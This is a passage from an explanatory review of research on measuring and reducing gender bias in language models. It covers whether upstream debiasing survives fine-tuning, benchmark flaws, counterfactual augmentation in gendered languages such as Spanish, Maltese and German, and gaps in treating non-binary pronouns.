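The best evidence for intrinsic measures comes from an experiment by Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, which *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) describes and extends. The researchers trained RoBERTa to recognise professions from several versions of Bias in Bios, including balanced ones and one without explicitly gendered words. They then measured how easily a second program could extract gender from each classifier's vectors. This accounted for 57% of the variation in one measure of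 unfairness on the task, but only 2.5% when Orgad and Belinkov took the intrinsic measure on WinoBias sentences instead of biographies.

An intrinsic measure can therefore be informative if it uses text from the task. But because these models had already learned the task, the experiment shows only that a classifier's vectors can reflect its behaviour. It does not show that debiasing a general model makes the classifiers built on it fairer.

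### What survives fine-tuning

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether bias in RoBERTa carries over to a classifier fine-tuned on Bias in Bios. Before fine-tuning, they applied SentenceDebias at various strengths, added random noise to the model's word vectors, or replaced the model with an untrained network of the same design. For each occupation, they measured the classifier's bias as its true positive rate for biographies with *she* divided by its rate for those with *he*.

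SentenceDebias made almost no difference. At every debiasing strength, the classifier recognised surgeons whose biographies used *he* about 1.3 times as often as those whose biographies used *she*. A network with no pretraining, which learned only from the biographies, had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations as the pretrained one (a correlation of 0.93).

The researchers then estimated how much each stage contributes:

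$$\log\frac{\text{TPR}_{she}}{\text{TPR}_{he}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 B + \beta_2 \pi + f + c$$

*B* is the pretrained model's bias about an occupation, and π is the share of *she* biographies for that occupation in the fine-tuning data. *f* and *c* account for differences between test sentences and between versions of the model. Reducing *B* by as much as SentenceDebias did for nurses corresponded to only a 0.5% change in the ratio, while a 10% increase in π corresponded to a 6.5% change.

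Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, reached a similar conclusion with the large versions of BERT and ALBERT. They applied one of three methods (CDA during pretraining, Context-Debias or SentenceDebias), then fine-tuned the models to classify biographies or detect toxic comments. None of the methods significantly narrowed the gap in true positive rates on its own. Deleting or swapping gendered words and names in the task's training text worked better, and using CDA in both pretraining and fine-tuning worked best.

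SentenceDebias did improve a second measure, the average change in a prediction when the tester swaps the genders in the text. If the probability of *surgeon* falls from 0.70 to 0.55 after the swap, the change is 0.15. SentenceDebias has an advantage here because it removes gender from the sentence vector that the classifier takes as input, so it acts closer to the decision than the other two methods.

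A classifier may still be able to recover gender information that debiasing seemed to remove. Tokpo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the vectors of words such as *she* from those of words such as *he*, then applied it to stereotyped words such as *nurse* and *engineer*. With ALBERT's vectors, it identified the stereotyped gender almost as accurately after SentenceDebias as before, though with less confidence.

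Tokpo and colleagues also criticise how Steed and colleagues measured bias before fine-tuning. The test compares the probabilities of *he* and *she* in sentences about occupations. SentenceDebias alters the pronouns' vectors, so it lowers the score even if the occupations keep their gender associations. It may therefore have removed less bias than it seemed to. This objection doesn't affect the result for the untrained network, which is stronger evidence.

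But that result comes from Bias in Bios, a dataset large enough for a network to learn stereotypes from scratch. A model fine-tuned on a few hundred examples would depend much more on what it learned in pretraining.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether fixing the fine-tuning data helps. When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of *he* and *she* biographies in each occupation, the pretrained model's bias hardly changed, although the imbalance had predicted that bias well. They point out that balancing the numbers doesn't change the wording of the biographies. The swaps in *How Far Can It Go?* may have worked better because they do change the wording.

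Some debiasing does survive later training. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) asked whether developers could reduce bias once, before adapting a model to several tasks. Steed and colleagues report that Jin's team found that an intermediate round of fine-tuning to reduce bias can also reduce it in later tasks. Unlike SentenceDebias, this fine-tuning changes the model's parameters.

People often adapt current language models by prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged, so no fine-tuning data can overwrite what the model learned earlier. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* studied prompted models, including Mistral, and reports that, unlike in the fine-tuning studies, bias in the pretrained model carries over. The negative results for fine-tuned classifiers are therefore a poor guide to prompted models.

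### Flaws in the tests

The tests are part of the problem. CrowS-Pairs has only 262 gender pairs, so each pair is worth about 0.4 points. In Meade and colleagues' table, CDA's improvement for BERT amounts to three pairs, and Self-Debias's for GPT-2 amounts to two. A model that chose at random would score between about 44 and 56 in 95% of tests, and untreated BERT scored 57.25, just above that range.

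Published scores also depend on details of the method. Liang and colleagues reported an average SEAT effect size of 0.35 for BERT, while Meade and colleagues reported 0.62 on what should be the same six gender tests. CDA lowered BERT's average in Guo and colleagues' comparison but raised it here. Different tests can give opposite results for the same model. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Context-Debias improved BERT's SEAT score and worsened its score on the pronoun test, while SentenceDebias did the reverse.

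Extrinsic measures have problems too, and the make-up of the test set is one of them. Suppose a classifier treats women and men identically. It recognises 80% of nurses and wrongly labels 1% of everyone else as nurses:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test set | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nurses | 90 | 10 |
| Nurses recognised | 72 | 8 |
| Others labelled as nurses | 9 | 10 |
| Precision | 89% | 44% |

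The gap in precision comes entirely from the shortage of male nurses in the test set. With 50 nurses of each gender, precision would be about 81% for both.

Orgad and Belinkov found the same kind of effect in Bias in Bios. On the original test set, the gender gap in precision correlated at 0.71 with the share of women in a profession. After they removed biographies until each profession had equal numbers of women and men, the correlation was −0.89. If a classifier labels too many women as nurses, those errors lower its precision for women once the test set is balanced. The correlation for the gap in true positive rates changed only from 0.78 to 0.75, so that measure is safer.

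Relying on a single measure is therefore risky, but common. Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias and found that a third reported only intrinsic measures. Most of the others used no more than three extrinsic ones.

Finally, a model may score better on StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs simply because debiasing has damaged it.

### Recent evidence

A treatment that makes a model worse may lower its bias score without doing anything specific about gender, because more capable models tend to be more biased. Trhlik and colleagues compared 16 standard language models and found a correlation of 0.75 between bias, measured by StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and performance on tests of grammar and basic world knowledge. The correlation was 0.83 among nine BabyLMs, which are models trained on about as many words as a 13-year-old may have heard.

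Trhlik and colleagues removed toxic sentences from the training text, which clearly reduced bias and slightly reduced performance. As a control, they removed the same number of harmless sentences, which reduced performance equally but bias much less. Rewriting the text with the perturber, a model Qian and colleagues had trained on people's rewrites, lowered bias more than CDA did and slightly improved performance. This is good evidence that debiasing during pretraining doesn't have to reduce performance.

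The experiments don't show that the debiased models behave more fairly in real tasks, because BabyLMs are too weak for such advanced tests. The results may also not hold for larger models. Trhlik and colleagues report that their main BabyLM responded to debiasing much as BERT did, with a correlation of 0.98. But this is a canonical correlation, which weights bias and performance to make the match as close as possible, and it is based on only a few methods.

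Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, changed the objective of fine-tuning instead of the text. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can do badly on a small group of examples without much penalty. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the error on whichever group *g* has the largest:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g \in G}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta),y)\big]$$

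RobustDebias uses a small network to group similar sentences, giving extra weight to types of bias that have few examples. It then trains the model mainly on the groups with the largest errors. For example, if three groups have errors of 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0, training concentrates on the third.

BERT fine-tuned with RobustDebias on sentences about gender, race and religion scored 52.3 on StereoSet, compared with 59.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same text. On the CrowS-Pairs gender pairs, it scored 52.3, compared with 57.7. Its StereoSet language modelling score was slightly higher, at 85.4 compared with 83.8.

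Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the method works for any dataset or task, but they didn't test it on a real task, and they measured ability only by the language modelling score. The method also relies on word lists more than they suggest, because its training sentences come from a dataset built with 594 descriptive terms, and setting its weights requires knowing which type of bias each sentence concerns. The stability of the results is also unclear, since the main text describes a single fine-tuning run per method and the appendix describes an average over five.

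Other recent results have similar weaknesses. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* reports that further training on CDA text cut BERT's bias score for *he* and *she* from 1.27 to 0.08, with no loss of task performance. These scores correspond to typical ratios of about 2.4 and about 1.06 between the two pronouns' probabilities. But every training sentence contained one of the 60 occupations also used in the test.

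All these comparisons cover BERT and its relatives, GPT-2 and older word embeddings, but no current flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Outside researchers can test how such a model answers, as Karvonen and Marks did with Claude 4 Sonnet, but they can't try CDA or concept erasure on it because they can't swap words in its training text or edit its vectors. The experiments therefore don't show whether these developers use any of the three families of methods or rely on post-training, or how well any of these approaches works on their models.

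*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a model's score on an intrinsic test can change while its behaviour in tasks stays the same. It also notes that researchers increasingly treat bias as a set of measurements that depend on context.

### Experiments that could settle the two claims

To test whether a lower intrinsic score leads to fairer behaviour, researchers could apply several debiasing methods to one model, each at several strengths and with several random seeds. They would then test every version with a prompt alone, after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, and after fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands. If lower scores do lead to fairer behaviour, the change in the intrinsic score should predict the change in the task gap, even for methods left out of the original analysis. If Steed and colleagues are right about fine-tuning data, the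 benefit of debiasing should shrink as the number of examples grows.

The tests would have to be larger than CrowS-Pairs. Measuring a score near 50 to within two points, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,400 independent pairs. The task data should contain equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, and the words in the intrinsic test should not come from the lists used for debiasing.

To test the second claim, researchers need to compare debiased models with models that have lost ability for other reasons. For each debiased model, they could train a control on the same amount of extra text without swaps, or remove the same number of random directions from the control's vectors. If the control's bias score falls as much, the drop is not specific to the debiasing method. Researchers should also decide in advance how large a loss of ability they would accept, and measure it in text the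 model writes as well as in fine-tuned tasks. Some tests should require correct use of gender, such as continuing a story about a queen with *she*.

For closed models, only the developers can run the full experiment. They could publish results for the same model before and after each stage of training, along with results for a version trained without the debiasing step, and let outside evaluators choose the tasks.

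## Languages with grammatical gender and people outside the two-gender lists

Researchers developed most of these methods for English and for two genders, which keeps the word lists simple. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so swapping *he* for *she* rarely affects the rest of the sentence, but in Spanish, German and Maltese, changing one word often requires changing several others. With only two genders, each gendered word needs only one partner, but a list of such pairs leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

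### Why a swap list fails in Spanish

In Spanish, articles and adjectives agree with the gender of their noun. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, illustrate the problem with a sentence that means "The German engineer is very skilled":

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | El ingeniero alemán es muy experto |
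| After swapping *ingeniero*–*ingeniera* | El ingeniera alemán es muy experto |
| Correct feminine version | La ingeniera alemana es muy experta |

The swap changes only one of the four words that have to change. Adding *el*–*la* and *alemán*–*alemana* to the list wouldn't solve the problem, because these words also agree with nouns that don't refer to people. The program would turn *el coche alemán* (the German car) into *la coche alemana*, which is wrong because *coche* is always masculine. A longer list doesn't help in Hebrew either, where verbs also agree in gender.

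### Changing one noun and repairing the sentence

Zmigrod and colleagues therefore change the gender of one noun and let a model work out the consequences, in four steps:

1. A program analyses the sentence. It finds each word's base form, part of speech and grammatical tags, such as masculine singular. It also builds a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on.
2. The program changes the noun's tag from masculine to feminine, or the reverse.
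3. A model infers which other tags have to change.
4. A neural network generates the new forms. From the base form *experto* and the tags for feminine singular, it produces *experta*.

The third step is the new part. The model gives every possible sequence of tags **m** a weight, which multiplies two factors for each word *i* and the word *j* that it depends on:

$$\text{weight}(\mathbf{m}) = \prod_{i \to j} \phi(m_i)\;\psi_{ij}(m_i, m_j)$$

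A sequence's probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all sequences. The factor ψ scores how well the tags of two linked words go together, given their parts of speech and the type of link. The model learns these scores from sentences that linguists have parsed, 14,187 in Spanish and 5,241 in Hebrew. The factor φ discourages unnecessary changes. It equals α if a word keeps its original tag and 1 otherwise. The researchers set α to about 2.7.

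Suppose that, next to a feminine noun, ψ is 20 for a feminine adjective and 1 for a masculine one. Keeping *alemán* masculine then scores 2.7 × 1, or 2.7, while making it feminine scores 1 × 20, or 20. The probability of *alemana* is 20/22.7, or 88%. The model doesn't use the words themselves, so what it learns from one adjective applies to all of them. It can also be trained without matching masculine and feminine sentences, which was necessary because no such collection existed.

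To test the method, native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand. The table compares the method with a few fixed rules, such as making Spanish articles and adjectives agree with their noun.

| Language and method | Changes that were correct (precision) | Necessary changes found (recall) | F1 | Words in the right form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, fixed rules | 97.0% | 51.5% | 67.2% | 86.3% |
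| Spanish, learned | 92.7% | 74.0% | 82.3% | 89.5% |
| Hebrew, fixed rules | 89.0% | 40.1% | 55.3% | 83.6% |
| Hebrew, learned | 87.1% | 62.4% | 72.7% | 86.8% |

The last column overstates performance because most of the words evidently didn't need to change. The Spanish rules got 86% of the words right despite missing about half the necessary changes. The recall figures are more informative. The learned method missed about a quarter of the necessary changes in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew.

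Conjunctions cause some of the errors. In *él es un ingeniero y escritor* (he is an engineer and writer), changing the gender of *ingeniero* doesn't reliably change the gender of *escritor*, because two nouns joined by *and* can have different genders and the model doesn't represent the fact that both describe the same man. Coreference links would add this information, but they would also create loops in the tree, and the model could no longer calculate the probabilities exactly.

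Zmigrod and colleagues then used the method to augment a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages and trained language models on the result. For each noun, they compared the probabilities of phrases such as *el ingeniero bueno* and *la ingeniera buena* (the good engineer). The table shows the logarithms of these probabilities, so values closer to zero indicate more likely phrases.

| Training text | *El ingeniero bueno* | *La ingeniera buena* | *El ingeniera bueno* (ungrammatical) |
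|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −27.6 | −31.3 | −32.2 |
| With one-word swaps | −27.8 | −31.7 | −27.1 |
| With repaired sentences | −28.5 | −30.5 | −33.5 |

The repaired sentences narrowed the gap between the two correct phrases from 3.7 to 2.0. The one-word swaps didn't narrow it, and they led the model to give the ungrammatical phrase a higher probability than either correct one.

Zmigrod and colleagues' method reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Except in Hebrew, it damaged the models' grammar less than one-word swaps did, and sometimes improved it. But the nouns in the test and in the augmented text came from the same lists, which ranged from 95 pairs in Hebrew to 259 in Spanish. The test therefore doesn't measure the method's effect on occupations missing from the lists.

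### An English list in Maltese

Maltese is a Semitic language with Romance influences, and its verbs and adjectives agree in gender. Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, tried four English debiasing methods on it, including CDA without correcting the surrounding words. They machine-translated the English gender list that Zhao and colleagues had compiled for gender-neutral GloVe, and a native-speaking linguist corrected the translation. Some pairs were lost because two English words had the same translation, as when *gal* and *chick* both became *tfajla*. Others were lost because a word, such as *brideprice*, had no Maltese equivalent. The final list had 193 pairs.

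The swap altered 17.4% of about 411,000 sentences, almost the same share as the original list altered in English text (18.3%), so the translated list still matched many gendered words. But the swap caused problems with grammatical agreement. In a sample of 200 swapped sentences, 25.5% contained grammatical errors, which would mean roughly 18,000 faulty sentences in the whole collection, too many to correct by hand.

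Galea and Borg fine-tuned BERTu, which was trained only on Maltese, and mBERTu, a multilingual model with extra training on Maltese. Besides CDA, they tried dropout, Auto-Debias and GuiDebias. GuiDebias fine-tunes a model on short gendered sentences and is designed to preserve the model's language ability.

| Treatment | BERTu, CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | BERTu, SEAT (ideal 0) | mBERTu, CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | mBERTu, SEAT (ideal 0) |
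|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 0.53 | 51.2 | 0.54 |
| CDA | 49.2 | 0.46 | 48.8 | 0.46 |
| Dropout | 53.9 | 0.74 | 50.2 | 0.35 |
| GuiDebias | 55.5 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.28 |
| Auto-Debias | 52.8 | 0.50 | 54.6 | 0.34 |

Galea and Borg conclude that CDA worked best. The BERTu results support this, but on CrowS-Pairs, CDA only moved mBERTu from 1.2 points above the ideal score to 1.2 below it. The CrowS-Pairs scores also seem to cover all nine kinds of bias in the dataset, since English BERT scored 60.5 in this study, compared with 58.0 on the gender pairs alone in Nangia and colleagues' original test. If so, much of the change in these scores has nothing to do with gender.

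The study didn't test the models on other language tasks, so it doesn't show how much harm the ungrammatical sentences did. The Spanish experiment suggests the harm could be considerable.

Tests written in English also need adapting. In one English template, the model has to complete "He never liked ___" with a noun. In the Maltese version, *Hu qatt ma jħobb ___*, the model supplied the ending *-ha*, which attaches to the verb and means *her*. Galea and Borg had to add the article *il-* to get a noun.

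### German tests that measure grammar

Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, tried to measure gender bias in the same way in English and German. They hid the word for the person in sentences such as "My mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work". They then compared the probability that BERT gave to *mother* when it could see the occupation with the probability when the occupation was hidden too:

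$$\text{association} = \ln\frac{P(\textit{mother}\mid\text{occupation visible})}{P(\textit{mother}\mid\text{occupation hidden})}$$

A positive score means the occupation makes the word more likely. The test used 60 occupations, divided into three groups by their share of women in US labour statistics.

| Occupations | English, words for women | English, words for men | German, words for women | German, words for men |
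|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| Mostly men | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |

The English scores follow the labour statistics, while the German ones are nearly the same for all three groups. The German sentence calls the mother a *Feuerwehrfrau*, literally a "fire brigade woman", so the occupation word itself reveals her gender. A score of 2.1 means that seeing such a word typically makes a word for a woman about eight times as likely, whether the job is nursing or plumbing, so the effect of grammar masks any stereotype. Bartl and colleagues showed that swapping genders in the fine-tuning text reduced bias in English BERT, but they had no valid way to test whether it did the same in German.

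Grammar also affects newer models that write German text. Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eight of them to describe a fictional person. The prompts gave no clue to the person's gender and used either *die Person* or *der Mensch*. Both nouns can refer to anyone, but *Person* is grammatically feminine and *Mensch* is masculine.

| Model | Descriptions of women | Person's gender matches the noun's |
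|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 80% |
| Mistral Nemo | 28% | 65% |

If half the prompts used each noun, these figures imply that GPT-4o mini described a woman about 94% of the time after *Person* but only 34% after *Mensch*. A tester who used only one of these nouns to translate the English word *person* would have reached opposite conclusions about which gender the model favours, depending on the noun chosen. Claude 3 Haiku described women almost regardless of the noun.

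Another difficulty is that German conventionally uses masculine job titles for people of any gender, a practice called the generic masculine. If a model favors *der Arzt* over *die Ärztin* (both mean "the doctor"), the cause may be an association of doctors with men or merely this convention. When Gnadt and colleagues adapted an English question-answering test to German, they had to drop 13 of its templates because they couldn't avoid gendered wording.

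### Separating grammatical from social gender in vectors

These results do not separate grammatical gender from social gender, a distinction made in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019). Grammatical gender is a class of nouns that determines agreement. Social gender covers the roles and traits that a society expects of people. The Spanish word *mesa* ("table") has only grammatical gender. The English word *librarian* has no grammatical gender, but it has a social gender for many readers.

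Word vectors mix grammatical gender with social gender, because nouns of the same grammatical gender appear next to the same articles and adjective endings. According to Bartl and colleagues, a 2019 study by Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg found that this makes the vectors of same-gender nouns more similar than the nouns' meanings justify, and that hard debiasing was ineffective on Italian and German vectors.

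A small example shows why. Suppose a vector's first number represents grammatical gender and its second social gender. The difference between *ingeniera* and *ingeniero* contains both, so the gender direction might be (0.8, 0.6). *Mesa*, at (1, 0), then has a gender component of 0.8, and hard debiasing would treat the table as strongly biased. The remedy is to estimate the grammatical direction *g* from nouns for things, and subtract it from the direction *s* found with pairs of words for people:

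$$\vec{s}_{\text{new}} = \vec{s} - (\vec{s}\cdot\vec{g})\,\vec{g}$$

With *g* at (1, 0), this leaves (0, 0.6), a purely social direction, and *mesa* no longer has any component along it. Xiao and Li credit Zhou and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2019 for fixed word vectors. Xiao and Li extended part of it to contextual vectors in 2026.

They removed the grammatical gender direction from Spanish and French word vectors. This should eliminate the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things but preserve the gap between forms such as *profesor* and *profesora*, which indicate a person's gender. Their best estimate of the direction was the difference between the masculine and feminine averages. Removing it shrank the first gap by 93%, while the second kept 82% of its size.

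This is a good result for cleaning up a measurement, but Xiao and Li did not remove social bias. They also left out occupations with a single form for both genders, such as the Spanish *periodista* (journalist). Those words would be especially useful for testing stereotypes, because their endings don't reveal a gender. Both languages have two grammatical genders, so the method might not carry over to German, which has three.

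### What a list of pairs does to everyone else

Non-binary people are neither exclusively men nor exclusively women. Many use singular *they*, and some use neopronouns, newer pronouns such as *xe* and *ze*. A swap list ignores all of these. Suppose a text has 102 sentences about nurses:

| | *she* | *he* | singular *they* | Share with *they* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 80 | 20 | 2 | 2% |
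| With swapped copy | 100 | 100 | 4 | 2% |

CDA balances *she* and *he* but leaves *they* as rare as before. Hard debiasing can do more harm because it treats every unlisted word as neutral. Unless someone adds *nonbinary* to the list of exceptions, the method deletes any gender information that the word's vector has along the masculine–feminine direction. The limits in *Men Also Like Shopping* apply to a ratio that counts only men and women.

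Cao and Daumé examined about 150 language-processing papers that mention gender. Of the 84 that dealt with social gender, 93% assumed there are only two genders. Of the 56 to which singular *they* or neopronouns were relevant, only two considered them.

They then assembled 95 documents in which more than half the pronouns are *they* or neopronouns, and ran five coreference systems on them. All five recognised at least 95% of the occurrences of *he* and *she* as referring to someone. On average, they recognised about 90% of the occurrences of *they* but only about 13% of the neopronouns, and two systems recognised no neopronouns at all. After recognising a pronoun, a system still has to link it to the right person.

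In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) traced part of the problem to the training text. English Wikipedia contained more than 15 million uses of *he*, 4.8 million of *she* and 4.9 million of *they*, mostly plural. *Xe* appeared 4,500 times, but mainly as the name of an organisation. *Ze* appeared 7,400 times, mostly as a Polish word. In GloVe vectors trained on this text, the nearest neighbours of *xe* included *gtx* and *py*.

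They also gave BERT a sentence such as "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment" and asked it to fill the blank in "___ was feeling sick". The first sentence shows which pronoun is correct. They used 919 names that both men and women use or that had little association with either.

| Pronoun in the first sentence | BERT continues with the matching pronoun |
|---|---|
| *his* | 86% |
| *her* | 79% |
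| *their* | 52% |
| *xir* | 0% |
| *zir* | 0% |

The figure for *they* is probably too low, because the template always uses *was*, and even singular *they* takes *were*. The zeros are almost inevitable, since BERT's vocabulary has no entry for *xe* or *ze*. BERT is also an old model, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. But Gnadt and colleagues also found a preference for two genders in newer models. When they asked the models to describe a person of unspecified gender, their classifiers could label 91% to 99% of the descriptions as about a man or a woman.

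The biases against non-binary and transgender people also differ from occupational stereotypes about men and women. Dev and colleagues found that words such as *nonbinary* had no strong link to typically male or female occupations. But the neighbours of *transman* and *transwoman* included *dishonest*, *careless* and *arrogant*, while those of *man* and *woman* included *good* and *loving*. A method that concentrates on occupation words such as *nurse* and *engineer* would miss these negative associations.

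### Extending the methods beyond pairs

In 2019, Manzini and colleagues extended hard debiasing from word pairs to sets of more than two words. A program can measure how far each word is from the average of its set, just as the original method uses the midpoint of each pair.

The method has trouble with pronouns because *they* can be singular or plural. Suppose the first number in a word's vector represents masculine or feminine and the second represents plural meaning, with *he* at (−1, 0), *she* at (1, 0) and *they* at (0, 3). The average is (0, 1), so the differences from it are (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (0, 2). The squares of the first numbers add up to 2, and the squares of the second add up to 6. Three quarters of the variation therefore comes from the difference between singular and plural, and the method would delete that direction first. Using *xe* instead would be worse, because its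 vector mostly reflects things that have nothing to do with people. A contextual model could avoid the problem with *they* if someone collected enough sentences that use it as a singular pronoun.

Augmentation can supply sentences with singular *they*. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) describes a version of CDA that replaces a pronoun with *they* only if a coreference program finds that it refers to a single person. This is meant to give the model clear examples of the singular use, which the plural use otherwise far outnumbers. Coreference programs have trouble with *they* and *xe*, but that matters less here because the program starts from ordinary pronouns, which it recognises well. The replacement also creates a small agreement problem in English, since "she was late" has to become "they were late", and a word list alone can't make that change.

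Neutral rewriting replaces gendered pronouns with *they* throughout a text. Dev and colleagues cite a 2021 proposal of this kind by Sun and colleagues, but object that models would still have too little text to learn many neopronouns, and that a single category for everyone who is neither a man nor a woman is itself inaccurate and harmful. Their survey of 19 non-binary people, all familiar with AI and nearly all white, illustrates the second objection. Sixteen used *they*, five used *she*, three used *he* and one used *xe*, and six used more than one set of pronouns. Rewriting every pronoun as *they* would be wrong for some respondents, as well as for most women and men.

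Neutral text could still reduce occupational stereotypes, because a model can't link *nurse* to *she* if the two never occur together. But it wouldn't teach the model to use the pronoun a person has asked for. Testing this would take a larger version of the BERT experiment, with correct verb forms and several sets of pronouns, run before and after training the model on neutral text.

### The case for starting with two genders

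Those who use binary lists can argue that the lists address the best-documented harms first, because the evidence on biographies, coreference and job applications mostly concerns women and men. *He* and *she* are also common enough to measure reliably, while *xe* is so rare that a score based on its vector would mean very little. Gnadt and colleagues defend their two-gender tests by noting that German makes it hard to refer to non-binary people, and they call for work that covers more than two genders.

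This is a reasonable argument about where to begin, but it is partly circular. Harms to non-binary people are poorly documented in this field largely because so few researchers looked for them, as Cao and Daumé's count shows. Improving how the existing methods balance *he* and *she* will not be enough to make them work for these people. A model needs examples that distinguish singular *they* from the plural, and for *xe* it first needs enough text that uses the word as a pronoun.
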